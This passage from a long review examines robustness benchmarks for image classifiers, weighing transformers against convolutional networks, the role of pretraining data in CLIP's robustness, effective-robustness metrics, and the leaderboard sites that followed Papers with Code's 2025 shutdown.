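|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.3% | 85.8% | 84.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 76.8% | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 64.6% | 64.2% | 61.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 58.2% | 59.5% | 47.1% |

ConvNeXt-L leads on four of the five sets and Swin-L on ImageNet-A, mostly by small margins. The two transformers differ from each other more than Swin-L differs from ConvNeXt-L. Pinto and colleagues also measured how well the networks' confidence matched their accuracy and how well they detected their own mistakes, and found "no clear winner".

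They also tested the popular explanation that self-attention helps a network use the whole image. They trained the networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with both halves indicating the same answer, and then randomised one half at a time. Accuracy stayed close to 100% for nearly every network when the photographs were random, but fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, when the digits were random. The transformers had relied on the digit, the easier half, just as the convolutional networks had.

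Preprocessing had a large effect on BiT's accuracy. Pinto and colleagues ran every model a second time with the preprocessing settings recommended by timm, the software library that supplied the weights. The smallest BiT model's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.1% on ImageNet and from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A. Their text mistakenly gives the 26.9% as 38.98%, which is the model's ImageNet-R score in their own table.

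This casts doubt on Paul and Chen's most striking number, a ratio implying that BiT-R101x3, the convolutional model in that comparison, scored about 6.5% on ImageNet-A. Pinto and colleagues measured 27.1% for a model of that name with standard preprocessing and 53.1% with the recommended settings, above ViT-L/16's 46.4%. The two papers may not have used the same weights. Still, the published evidence supports either a fourfold lead for the transformer or a seven-point lead for the convolutional network.

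The choice of metric can also exaggerate a gap. Paul and Chen had also found transformers better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes, using a score that depends on which group counts as "positive". Pinto and colleagues got scores of 64.6 for ViT-L/16 and 23.3 for the smallest BiT when they treated the 2,000 unfamiliar images as positive, but 97.9 and 90.2 when they treated the 10,000 ordinary images as positive.

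### Which part of the claim survived

Early vision transformers were more robust to corruptions and several distribution shifts than ordinary ResNets of similar size, and a better training recipe for the ResNet removed only part of that lead. However, Wang and colleagues' networks and ConvNeXt match or beat transformers in robustness without self-attention, so the broader claim that self-attention makes transformers more robust than convolutional networks does not hold up.

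The adversarial results are less settled. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) lists studies on both sides and shows that a comparison can depend on the strength of the attack. In the later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues still find ordinarily trained transformers more robust than convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, but report that modern convolutional designs narrow the gap. With adversarial training, transformers and convolutional networks are close in robustness. In the RobustBench table, the ARES paper's Swin-L is 1.1 points ahead of its ConvNeXt-L.

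### Forty-nine architectures with aligned training

Tang, Gong and colleagues had reached a different result in *Robust ART* (2021), a much larger controlled comparison. They trained 49 architectures with aligned settings, and separately varied more than ten training techniques, such as augmentation, label smoothing and the choice of optimiser. They tested the models on adversarial attacks, on "natural noises" such as ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, and on "system noises", which are small differences in how software decodes and resizes an image.

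At comparable sizes, convolutional networks did best on natural and system noises, and transformers did best against adversarial attacks. The five most robust models on ImageNet-C were all convolutional, which conflicts with Bai and colleagues' finding that DeiT beats ResNets on that benchmark. The adversarial ranking fits their experiment better, since their ordinarily trained transformer also had a small advantage under attack.

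The shared recipe may explain the conflict. In Tang and colleagues' ranking on clean images, ResNet-152 came fourth and the transformer Swin-B fifth. The order reverses with recipes better suited to each model. Swin-B scores 83.1% in Pinto and colleagues' tests without extra data, and ResNet-152 reaches 82.4% in Wightman and colleagues'. The shared recipe seems to have favored convolutional networks, which would also help them on corrupted images.

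Adversarial training improved transformers' robustness to all three types of noise. Larger models were usually more robust, but neither greater size nor extra data helped some lightweight architectures.

### Matched groups among 326 published models

To avoid retraining, Hesse and colleagues tested 326 published models on nine measures: accuracy, the three kinds of robustness, calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), balance between classes, focus on the object over the background, reliance on shape over texture, and number of parameters. To study one factor, they compared only architectures available in every version, for instance with and without adversarial training. This controls for architecture, but other details of the recipes can still differ.

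Training on ImageNet-21k improved calibration, clean accuracy and corruption robustness. Adversarial training made models rely more on shape, but made their accuracy vary more across classes.

The effect of self-supervised pretraining depended on how the models were then trained. With a linear classifier on frozen features, self-supervised models did worse than supervised ones on most measures, but better on distribution shift, calibration and shape bias. With full fine-tuning, they did better on most measures but not on calibration. Hesse and colleagues think the larger datasets typical of self-supervised pretraining probably explain part of this benefit, so it isn't clear how much the method itself contributes.

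Hesse and colleagues warn that each measure is only a stand-in for the property it represents, and that other protocols could lead to other conclusions. For example, they score robustness as a ratio to clean accuracy. In Hendrycks and colleagues' ImageNet-R experiment, adversarial training would raise such a ratio from 39% to 42%, even though the network recognised fewer renditions. Hesse and colleagues also checked their measure of robustness to attacks against AutoAttack and reached very similar conclusions.

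### Tuning each architecture under the same budget

Training two networks with the same recipe removes one difference between them, but the recipe can suit one better than the other. Shao and colleagues raised this objection to Bai and colleagues' experiment and used published models that their developers had tuned separately. This made training differ between the networks again, because the main ViTs were pretrained on 14 million images and most of the convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet-1k.

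Wightman and colleagues tried a third approach. They gave ResNet-50 and DeiT-S the same 300 epochs and the same batch size, and worked hard to find the best recipe for each. The result was A2 for ResNet-50 and a recipe called T2 for DeiT-S. They then trained both networks with both recipes:

| Network | ImageNet, A2 | ImageNet, T2 | ImageNetV2, A2 | ImageNetV2, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
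| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% | 68.1% | 69.2% |

A paper that trained both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with A2 would conclude that ResNet-50 is more accurate on ImageNet, and a paper that used T2 would conclude the opposite. Both papers could accurately report training the two networks in the same way. With each network's own best recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.3 on ImageNetV2.

This is the fairest of the three approaches, but it requires a lot of computation. One A2 run takes 220 GPU-hours, so trying 100 settings for a single architecture would occupy one GPU for two and a half years. Equal epochs also don't guarantee equal effort, because researchers may know one architecture better or search its settings more cleverly.

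The metric used to tune a recipe also affects the comparison. Wightman and colleagues chose recipes by clean accuracy, which does not necessarily favor the most robust ones. Of the five augmentation settings that Bai and colleagues list for ResNet-50, the one with the best mCE had the lowest clean accuracy, so tuning for clean accuracy would have ruled it out.

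## Pretraining data: comparing models that have seen different images

Model soups, made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks, lead HyperAI's copy of the ImageNet-R table by a wide margin. Five of the rows, with the data each model saw before fine-tuning, are:

| Model | Pretraining data | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Model soups (BASIC-L) | billions of images with text | 3.90% |
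| Model soups (ViT-G/14) | JFT-3B, about 3 billion images | 4.54% |
| CAR-FT (CLIP, ViT-L/14) | 400 million images with captions | 10.3% |
| FAN-Hybrid-L | ImageNet-21k, about 14 million images | 28.9% |
| MAE (ViT-H) | ImageNet-1k only | 33.5% |

Averaging explains very little of the lead held by the top rows, even though they are named after the averaging method. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report average accuracy on five shifted test sets, including ImageNet-R. The published ViT-G/14 scored 82.06%, the best of their own fine-tuned versions 84.68%, and the averaged model, or soup, 85.02%. Averaging therefore added 0.34 points over the best single network. Most of the gap between 4.54% and 28.9% must come from elsewhere, and pretraining data is the obvious candidate. Two other rows support this, both for ConvFormer-B36 tested at 384 pixels. Its error is 47.8%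 without ImageNet-21k pretraining and 33.5% with it.

The archived table for ObjectNet, a set of images of household objects in unusual positions, also mixes zero-shot classifiers with fine-tuned networks. The first three entries, CoCa (82.7%), LiT (82.5%) and BASIC (82.3%), are zero-shot, and the fine-tuned ViT-G/14 networks that follow score about 79%. No column separates the two kinds. The flag for extra data doesn't help, since it is "Yes" in 103 of the 105 rows, including AlexNet's.

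Three ObjectNet rows allow a fairly clean comparison because they come from one paper and share one architecture, a very wide ResNet-152. This network, BiT, scores 36.0% after training on ImageNet-1k, 47.0% with ImageNet-21k and 58.7% with JFT's 300 million images. Each larger dataset adds 11 or 12 points.

### CLIP's gain in 2021

Before 2021, models trained on more data were the main exceptions to the rule that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted images. Taori and colleagues looked at models more accurate than ResNet-50 and found that most of those that clearly beat this prediction had trained on much more data than ImageNet. Some models with extra data gained nothing from it.

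CLIP's gain was far larger. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the best zero-shot CLIP model matches an ordinary ResNet-101 on ImageNet, with 76.2% accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven naturally shifted test sets. In the ObjectNet table, CLIP scores 72.3% and an ordinary ResNet-152 scores 29.6%.

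*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds the advantage mostly on natural distribution shifts. CLIP was much more vulnerable than standard models to typographic attacks, which put misleading words into the picture. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that supervised models beat CLIP on most robustness sets, with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as the exceptions. A likely reason is that the supervised models had trained on ImageNet's classes, which all these sets use.

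CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that its developers could not say what had caused its gain in robustness. They thought zero-shot use might matter, because a model that never trains on ImageNet can't learn patterns that hold only there. They also named the large, varied pretraining dataset and the use of language as possible causes.

### Testing the explanations one at a time

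*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images it contains, the use of language during training, the text prompts used in testing, and the loss function. CLIP's developers had already found that architecture and model size made no difference to effective robustness, which is accuracy on other test sets beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

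To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks on the same 463,622 ImageNet images. The first learned from images paired with text, as CLIP does, using the original titles, descriptions and tags recovered from Flickr, the source of much of ImageNet. The second used ordinary class labels. The network trained with labels was more accurate on ImageNet (48.7% compared with 31.5%), but both followed the same trend on the shifted sets, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the text-trained network with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy without adding effective robustness.

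Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse. They kept YFCC-15M, a dataset of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does give robustness, and removed most of the language. They first trained a vision transformer on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of them, which they had labeled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
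|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images only, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, although the second had no language model at all.

The other possible explanations had no better support. Earlier studies had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against dataset size alone as the explanation. More than a hundred variations of the prompts produced no gain beyond what mixing in random guesses would give. Networks trained on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness.

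Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution is the dominant cause. Language helps indirectly, because captions make it easy to collect a varied dataset without paying people to label it. The evidence against language as a direct cause is strong, since both arms of the experiment used the same images. The evidence for their claim that diversity makes the web data better is weaker. They compared different collections of images without varying diversity by itself, so another property could be responsible.

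### What fine-tuning on ImageNet gives back

CLIP's developers also trained a linear classifier on its frozen features with ImageNet labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, as expected of a set built to copy ImageNet, but fell 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

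Fine-tuning all the weights can cost more. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) gives results for a smaller CLIP, ViT-B/32:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 75.9% | +12.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 55.9% | 64.7% | +8.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3% | 39.8% | −2.5 |
| ObjectNet | 44.5% | 39.5% | −5.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4% | 20.0% | −11.4 |
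| ImageNet-R | 69.3% | 57.0% | −12.3 |

The fine-tuned and zero-shot networks have the same pretraining, but the fine-tuned one would rank far above the zero-shot one on an ImageNet leaderboard and far below it on an ImageNet-R leaderboard.

Sources disagree about how much robustness remains after further training. CLIP's developers found that the benefit almost entirely disappeared with a fully trained linear classifier, but *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that fine-tuned CLIP models keep a significant part of it. The details of fine-tuning seem to matter a lot. Wortsman and colleagues' two most accurate fine-tuned versions of ViT-B/32 scored 80.4% and 79.9% on ImageNet, but 47.8% and 43.9% on the shifted sets.

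The loss is also avoidable. WiSE-FT, the method of *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), averages the weights of the zero-shot network and its fine-tuned version:

weights = (1 − *α*) × zero-shot + *α* × fine-tuned

For CLIP ViT-B/16, setting *α* to 0.35 raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 79.7% and average accuracy on the shifted test sets from 58.1% to 63.4%. Training on ImageNet therefore doesn't have to make a network less accurate on other images.

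### Effective robustness with two reference sets

The studies of CLIP's robustness calculated effective robustness from ImageNet accuracy alone. This works for models trained on ImageNet. But a model trained on web pictures has a disadvantage on ImageNet, because its training images are less like ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy is low for its general ability, so the accuracy predicted for it on shifted test sets is also low, and the model appears unusually robust.

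Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of reference set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when the reference was accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

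Their correction uses both accuracies, *a*₁ on ImageNet and *a*₂ on the web pictures, to predict the shifted accuracy:

logit(predicted accuracy) = *w*₁ · logit(*a*₁) + *w*₂ · logit(*a*₂) + *b*

A regression over many models determines *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*, which define a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy.

Take two invented models tested on drawings:

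| | ImageNet | Web pictures | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained on ImageNet | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| Model B, trained on web pictures | 75% | 80% | 67% |

If the line for ImageNet models predicts 38% on drawings at 75% ImageNet accuracy, B has an effective robustness of 67 − 38 = 29 points. Now suppose the plane has *w*₁ = 0.3, *w*₂ = 0.8 and *b* = −0.8. The logits of 75%, 50% and 80% are 1.10, 0 and 1.39.

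1. For A, 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.8 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.47, which converts back to 38%.
2. For B, 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.8 = 0.64, which converts back to 65%.
3. B's effective robustness is now 67 − 65 = 2 points.

B is still 29 points better on drawings, but its accuracy on web pictures now accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Shi and colleagues' real models behaved much like this. They fitted 107 models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (a public collection of web pictures with captions) or on mixtures of the two. ImageNet accuracy alone explained 21.6% of the variation in their ImageNet-R scores on the logit scale, and both accuracies together explained 98.2%. Averaged over four shifted sets, effective robustness changed as follows:

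| Models | ImageNet as the only reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|
| 37 trained on ImageNet | −5.1 points | 0.0 |
| 14 trained on LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | 22.6 | 1.3 |
| LAION models fine-tuned with WiSE-FT | 8.3 | 4.7 |

Some of the improvement for the first two groups is unsurprising, because accuracy on LAION pictures largely indicates whether a model was trained on LAION, so the regression can absorb a difference between the groups. The OpenCLIP result is better evidence, because Shi and colleagues downloaded those models and didn't use them in the fit. But although the average is small, a gain of 7.5 points remains on ImageNet-R.

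The method needs a test set that matches each model's training data. Shi and colleagues made theirs by matching captions to class names, which is impossible for private collections such as the one behind OpenAI's CLIP. They also caution that the shifted sets may no longer differ much from what web-trained models have seen. If LAION contains many drawings, a score of zero on ImageNet-R means that the model does about as well on drawings as its training would suggest, not that it is bad at them.

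### Removing familiar pictures from web data

Researchers built ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch to differ from ImageNet's photographs, but their images may still resemble web images used for pretraining. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of sketches with no similar images in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there.

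To measure the effect on the overall score, they retrained CLIP without the pictures most similar to the test images. They began with 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training set. Using CLIP's features to measure similarity, they found the picture in ImageNet's training set most similar to each test image and deleted every web picture that was more similar. The remaining data was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training set is.

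| Web pictures removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million close to ImageNet-Sketch | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million close to ImageNet-R | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Retraining CLIP without the similar pictures lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only slightly, to 44.8%. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy but trained only on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14%. The similar pictures therefore explained about 5 points of CLIP's advantage of more than 30.

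The experiment's authors recognised that their pruning left other sketches in the data. Deleting the pictures closest to a sketch of a dog, for example, leaves sketches of cats and chairs, from which the model can still learn what sketches look like. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, trained classifiers on part of these, and kept only the pictures that the classifiers labelled with high confidence, which were 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. At least 6.4% of the data left after the 2023 pruning were renditions.

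They then trained CLIP models on datasets of equal size:

| 57 million training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Replacing some of the natural images with renditions nearly doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed it on natural images. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed stray natural images from the rendition test sets, the accuracy of the model trained without renditions fell to 17.8%. That model's relative disadvantage was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. They infer that the pattern would continue at larger scales, but they had too few renditions to test it with the billions of images used to train the models at the top of the ImageNet-R leaderboard.

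For renditions, the second experiment overturns the main conclusion of the first. Having close copies of the test pictures in the training data makes little difference, but having other pictures in the same style makes a large one. On the photographs in ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, however, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so exposure to drawings can't explain CLIP's lead on ObjectNet.

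### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C has the same problem as ImageNet-R, because web collections are full of blurred and compressed pictures. *LAION-C* shows examples from LAION-400M that resemble each of ImageNet-C's four groups of corruptions. LAION is also nearer to ImageNet-C (about 40) than to the paper's new benchmark (about 70) on a standard measure of the distance between image collections.

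The new benchmark applies six artificial distortions, at five strengths each, to 4,368 ImageNet validation images. It reduces the task to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the test too. Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class.

| Distortion | What it does | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% |
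| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Stickers | Pastes on up to 1,200 scraps of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with up to 1,000 shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |

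The best single model, a large transformer called EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The best human results averaged 55.2%, and the average person scored 47.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset. A ResNet-50 trained with the A1 recipe scored 19.9%, although its ImageNet accuracy was 81.2%.

These results are evidence that large models' robustness doesn't come only from familiarity with the test distortions. But their lead over people comes mainly from stickers, shapes and the checkerboard. At full strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object and shapes about 93%, and the developers suspect that models get the answer partly from the background. For example, a model could guess "boat" from a strip of water without recognising the boat behind the stickers.

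A model may score low on distorted images because the distortion is unfamiliar or because it destroys the information needed for an answer. To distinguish these causes, the developers fine-tuned a large vision transformer on distorted training images. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so most of the information was still there.

The new test also changes some rankings. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's *τ*) was 0.66, so about 17% of model pairs changed order. Web pretraining did not guarantee a good score. Two ViT-B models had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, but the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k (85.5%) scored 47.1% and the one pretrained on LAION with CLIP's method (85.4%) scored 36.4%. The LAION model used larger patches, however, so the pretraining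 data may not explain the gap.

LAION-C will measure unfamiliar distortions only as long as developers don't train on them. Its developers ask that nobody do so except for analysis.

### How much more data helps

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 published models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their "attacks" were colour changes, geometric masks, pasted objects, ImageNet-C's corruptions and ImageNet-R's renditions. None of these involves searching for a small change that fools a particular network, so the results provide little evidence about adversarial robustness in RobustBench's sense.

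They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Across the models it followed

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

Ten times as much data was therefore associated with a reduction of only 3.2 points, compared with 13.4 points for ten times as many parameters. Over the full range of data, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the formula gives a fall from about 36% to 23%. Larger models tended to be trained on more data (the correlation was 0.59), so some of the 3.2 points may be due to model size.

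The largest DINOv2 had the lowest rate, 10.3%, while the formula predicts about 30% for its 142 million images. SigLIP models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that selecting data carefully matters more than quantity. But DINOv2's data included all of ImageNet-22k, so that data may have been better in general, or just closer to the test images. The 36 models also differed in architecture and in whether they were zero-shot, fine-tuned or frozen, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

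### Useful robustness and credit for a method

A classifier that gets 96% of ImageNet-R right is probably a good choice for someone who needs to sort scanned drawings, whether its accuracy comes from a clever method or from training on millions of other drawings. Fang and colleagues take a similar view when they recommend dataset design as a promising way to make models more robust. On this view, subtracting the effect of the data, as Shi and colleagues do, removes what makes the model useful.

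That argument is right for choosing a model, with two reservations. First, copies of test images in the training data inflate a model's score, and the user won't see that gain on their own drawings, which are unlikely to be in the data. Second, familiarity with a style helps only with that style. A high score on ImageNet-R is weak evidence that a model will handle thermal images or a new kind of camera fault. An unfamiliar test such as LAION-C is a better guide to how a model handles unexpected images, though its distortions are artificial.

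Whether a *method* deserves the credit is a separate question, and answering it requires models pretrained on the same data. A new architecture or fine-tuning technique should beat a baseline with the same pretraining, as the soup did by 0.34 points. Where no such baseline exists, researchers can at least use reference sets from both training distributions to see how much of the gap the data could explain. Researchers outside Google can't do either of these for networks pretrained on JFT, because Google has not released the images.

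## After Papers with Code closed in 2025: successor tables and proposals for comparable reporting

Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut down Papers with Code without notice on July 24 or 25, 2025. Users first saw server errors. Within days, the address redirected to Trending Papers, a page of popular papers and their code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), Papers with Code had 9,327 leaderboards, 5,628 datasets, and 79,817 links between papers and code when it closed. Coursera, which takes its closing date from CodeSOTA, says the site had about 1,500 leaderboards when Facebook bought it.

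Trending Papers has no result tables like those on Papers with Code, but Hugging Face does run leaderboards. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) points out that Papers with Code accepted scores from any source, while Hugging Face requires a public model that works with its evaluation software. This requirement makes scores easier to check but excludes networks with private weights.

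### The archive and its copies

The data from Papers with Code is still on GitHub, in files last updated on September 8, 2025, and Hugging Face has a mirror. The licence lets anyone reuse the data if they give credit. Papers With Code 2 draws on this archive and invites new results, while OpenCodePapers is a static copy. OpenCodePapers and HyperAI's *Image Classification* both list CoCa as the ImageNet leader.

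CodeSOTA writes that the data survived and only the integrated site was lost. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* says the loss includes historical tables and is not fully recoverable. The missing ImageNet rows for the largest CoAtNet and ViT-G are consistent with the paper's account, although someone may have removed them before the closure. The surviving copies also contain the old mistakes, such as wrong flags for extra training data.

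### CodeSOTA's labels and dates

CodeSOTA presents itself as a stricter successor to Papers with Code. It promises that every submission comes with code and that a row which doesn't run won't appear, but it also accepts dated source links where it can't reproduce a result. Of the 22 rows in its *ImageNet-1K* table, 6 are labeled "verified" and 16 are labeled "vendor", including CoCa in first place.

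One row lists 80.4% for a ResNet-50 trained with recipe A3. Wightman and colleagues reported 78.1% for A3 and 80.4% for A1, so the row almost certainly pairs A3's name with A1's score. The mistake matters when choosing a recipe, because training with A1 takes about seven times as long as with A3.

CodeSOTA dates CoCa, a 2022 model, to December 2025 because it had no release date for the model. According to a note on the site, when a release date is missing, CodeSOTA shows the date on which it accessed the source. But it also uses these dates to work out which model held the record. Its list of record-breaking ImageNet models has a single entry, CoCa on December 18, 2025, and leaves out the models that held the record earlier.

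CodeSOTA's newer table dates all 22 rows to 2026. CodeSOTA greys out any row that an earlier or same-year result had already beaten, so with the same year on every row, everything below CoCa should be grey. CodeSOTA's *ImageNet (ILSVRC)* table correctly dates CoCa to May 2022. Another CodeSOTA table divides 47 results among "accuracy", "top-1-accuracy" and "pass@1", although "pass@1" normally measures programs that write code. "Accuracy" and "top-1-accuracy" are probably the same measure under two names. Papers with Code had duplicate tables for the same reason.

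### The 2026 relaunch

In June 2026 Niels Rogge, of Hugging Face's open-source team, relaunched Papers with Code under its old name at a new address. AI agents read the papers and fill in the leaderboards, and at launch Rogge checked the results himself. He started with prominent papers that he knew held records. This quickly gets the top of a table right, but it leaves out the ordinary results that show what a typical model scores.

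The site has since grown. Rogge, in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*, describes a search system that covers more than 110,000 papers and is updated hourly. A paper's inclusion in the search does not mean that anyone has checked its scores.

The best description of the new ImageNet table comes from *VanillaBench*, a study that used it in July 2026. The table had 105 entries, about a tenth as many as HyperAI's copy of the old one, with scores from 38.1% to 91.0%. *VanillaBench* says that Hugging Face had curated and trimmed the tables. It isn't clear how many of the 105 entries came from the archive and how many from newly read papers.

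*VanillaBench* is missing some records. The best score it found for 2021 was 90.20%, although CoAtNet reached 90.88% that year. It also omits the 91.1% from BASIC-L trained with Lion.

| Site | Source of its ImageNet table | Rows | First row |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAI | copy of the old table | 1,058 | CoCa, 91.0% |
| CodeSOTA | its own collection | 22 | CoCa, 91% |
| Relaunched Papers with Code | curated by Hugging Face | 105 | CoCa, 91.0% |
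| Wizwand | one group of comparable results | 28 | DINOv3, 87.1% |

Unlike the others, Wizwand has used a language model since February 2026 to decide which results are similar enough to share a table, according to Coursera. One of the resulting small tables is *Image Classification on ImageNet 1K (test) (Top-1 Accuracy and GAIN)*. All 28 of its rows are dated June 2025, so they may come from a single paper. Such a table may be fairer than one long list, but its top score is almost four points below CoCa's, so readers can't use it to find the best ImageNet score.

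### What AI can read from a paper

AxCell, the extraction program used by Papers with Code, recovered less than a quarter of the test results without human help. Timmer, Wan and Hou reviewed ten such systems in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (2025). The systems usually had an F1 above 80 when they only had to find the task, dataset and metric. Extracting the score as well was harder, and a recent system built on GPT-4 had an F1 of about 70.

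Even comparisons of extraction systems depend on the protocol. Timmer and colleagues repeated one published experiment and found that recall was 47.5% when they averaged it paper by paper, but 34.9% when they pooled all the results.

Language models can now copy scores from a table correctly, but some still leave out results. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026), which covers machine learning on networks of connected items such as molecules or citations, tested six language models on a table with 26 scores. Every score they copied was correct, but three models skipped the same nine rows, which described variants of other methods and looked like side experiments.

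Ritzert's system processes about 20 papers an hour on two graphics processors. At that rate, 110,000 papers would take about 230 days, so the scale is manageable. Deciding whether two results are comparable is harder, and Ritzert says it is difficult even for people. His leaderboard compares only results that use the same metric and checks for outliers, but he acknowledges that it may still mix test protocols.

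On the relaunched Papers with Code, an agent can probably be trusted to copy "88.4%" from a paper, but it is less clear whether it would notice that the network used 512-pixel images or private training data.

### VanillaBench: the accuracy cost of robustness

RobustBench, the leaderboard for adversarial robustness, lists each model's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model would score. A reader who sees 78% therefore can't tell whether robustness cost 2 points or 10. Niklas Bunzel, a security researcher at Fraunhofer SIT, built VanillaBench to fill this gap by joining RobustBench to the relaunched accuracy tables. For each robust model he calculated

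gap = accuracy of an ordinary reference model − clean accuracy of the robust model

He did this for 186 entries on three image datasets. The 30 ImageNet entries, all tested at the 4/255 limit, have an average clean accuracy of 73.1%. How far behind that is depends on the reference:

| Ordinary reference | Reference accuracy | Mean gap | Smallest and largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in the table | 91.0% | 17.9 points | 9.5 and 38.1 |
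| Median of the ten best | 89.85% | 16.7 points | 8.4 and 36.9 |
| Median of all 105 | 82.6% | 9.5 points | 1.1 and 29.7 |
| Same architecture | 83.1% (median) | 8.5 points | −0.4 and 20.5 |

The gap to the best model is about twice the gap to the same architecture, because many robust models use older or smaller networks. A ResNet-18 would be far behind CoCa even without adversarial training.

The average clean accuracy of robust models also rose, from 60.3% in 2020 to 77.4% in 2024. The best ordinary score barely changed, so the gap between the two fell from about 30 points to 14. Part of this improvement must come from better architectures, since nearly all the early entries were ResNets.

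According to *VanillaBench*, 29 of the 30 ImageNet entries used no extra training data. A fair reference for them would be an ordinary model that also learned only from ImageNet-1k. Bunzel tried to find one using the table's extra-data flag, but the best model marked as using no extra data again scored 91.0%. This is evidently CoCa, which Google pretrained on web images and text.

Other rows besides CoCa's are mislabelled. The median of the ten best "no extra data" models is 89.85%, the same as for all models, so at least five of them score that much or more. In Byerly and colleagues' review, the best model without extra images was VOLO-D5, at 87.1%. Using VOLO-D5 as the reference would reduce the mean gap from 17.9 points to 14.0. A later model may have scored somewhat higher without extra data, in which case the gap would be between 14.0 and 17.9 points.

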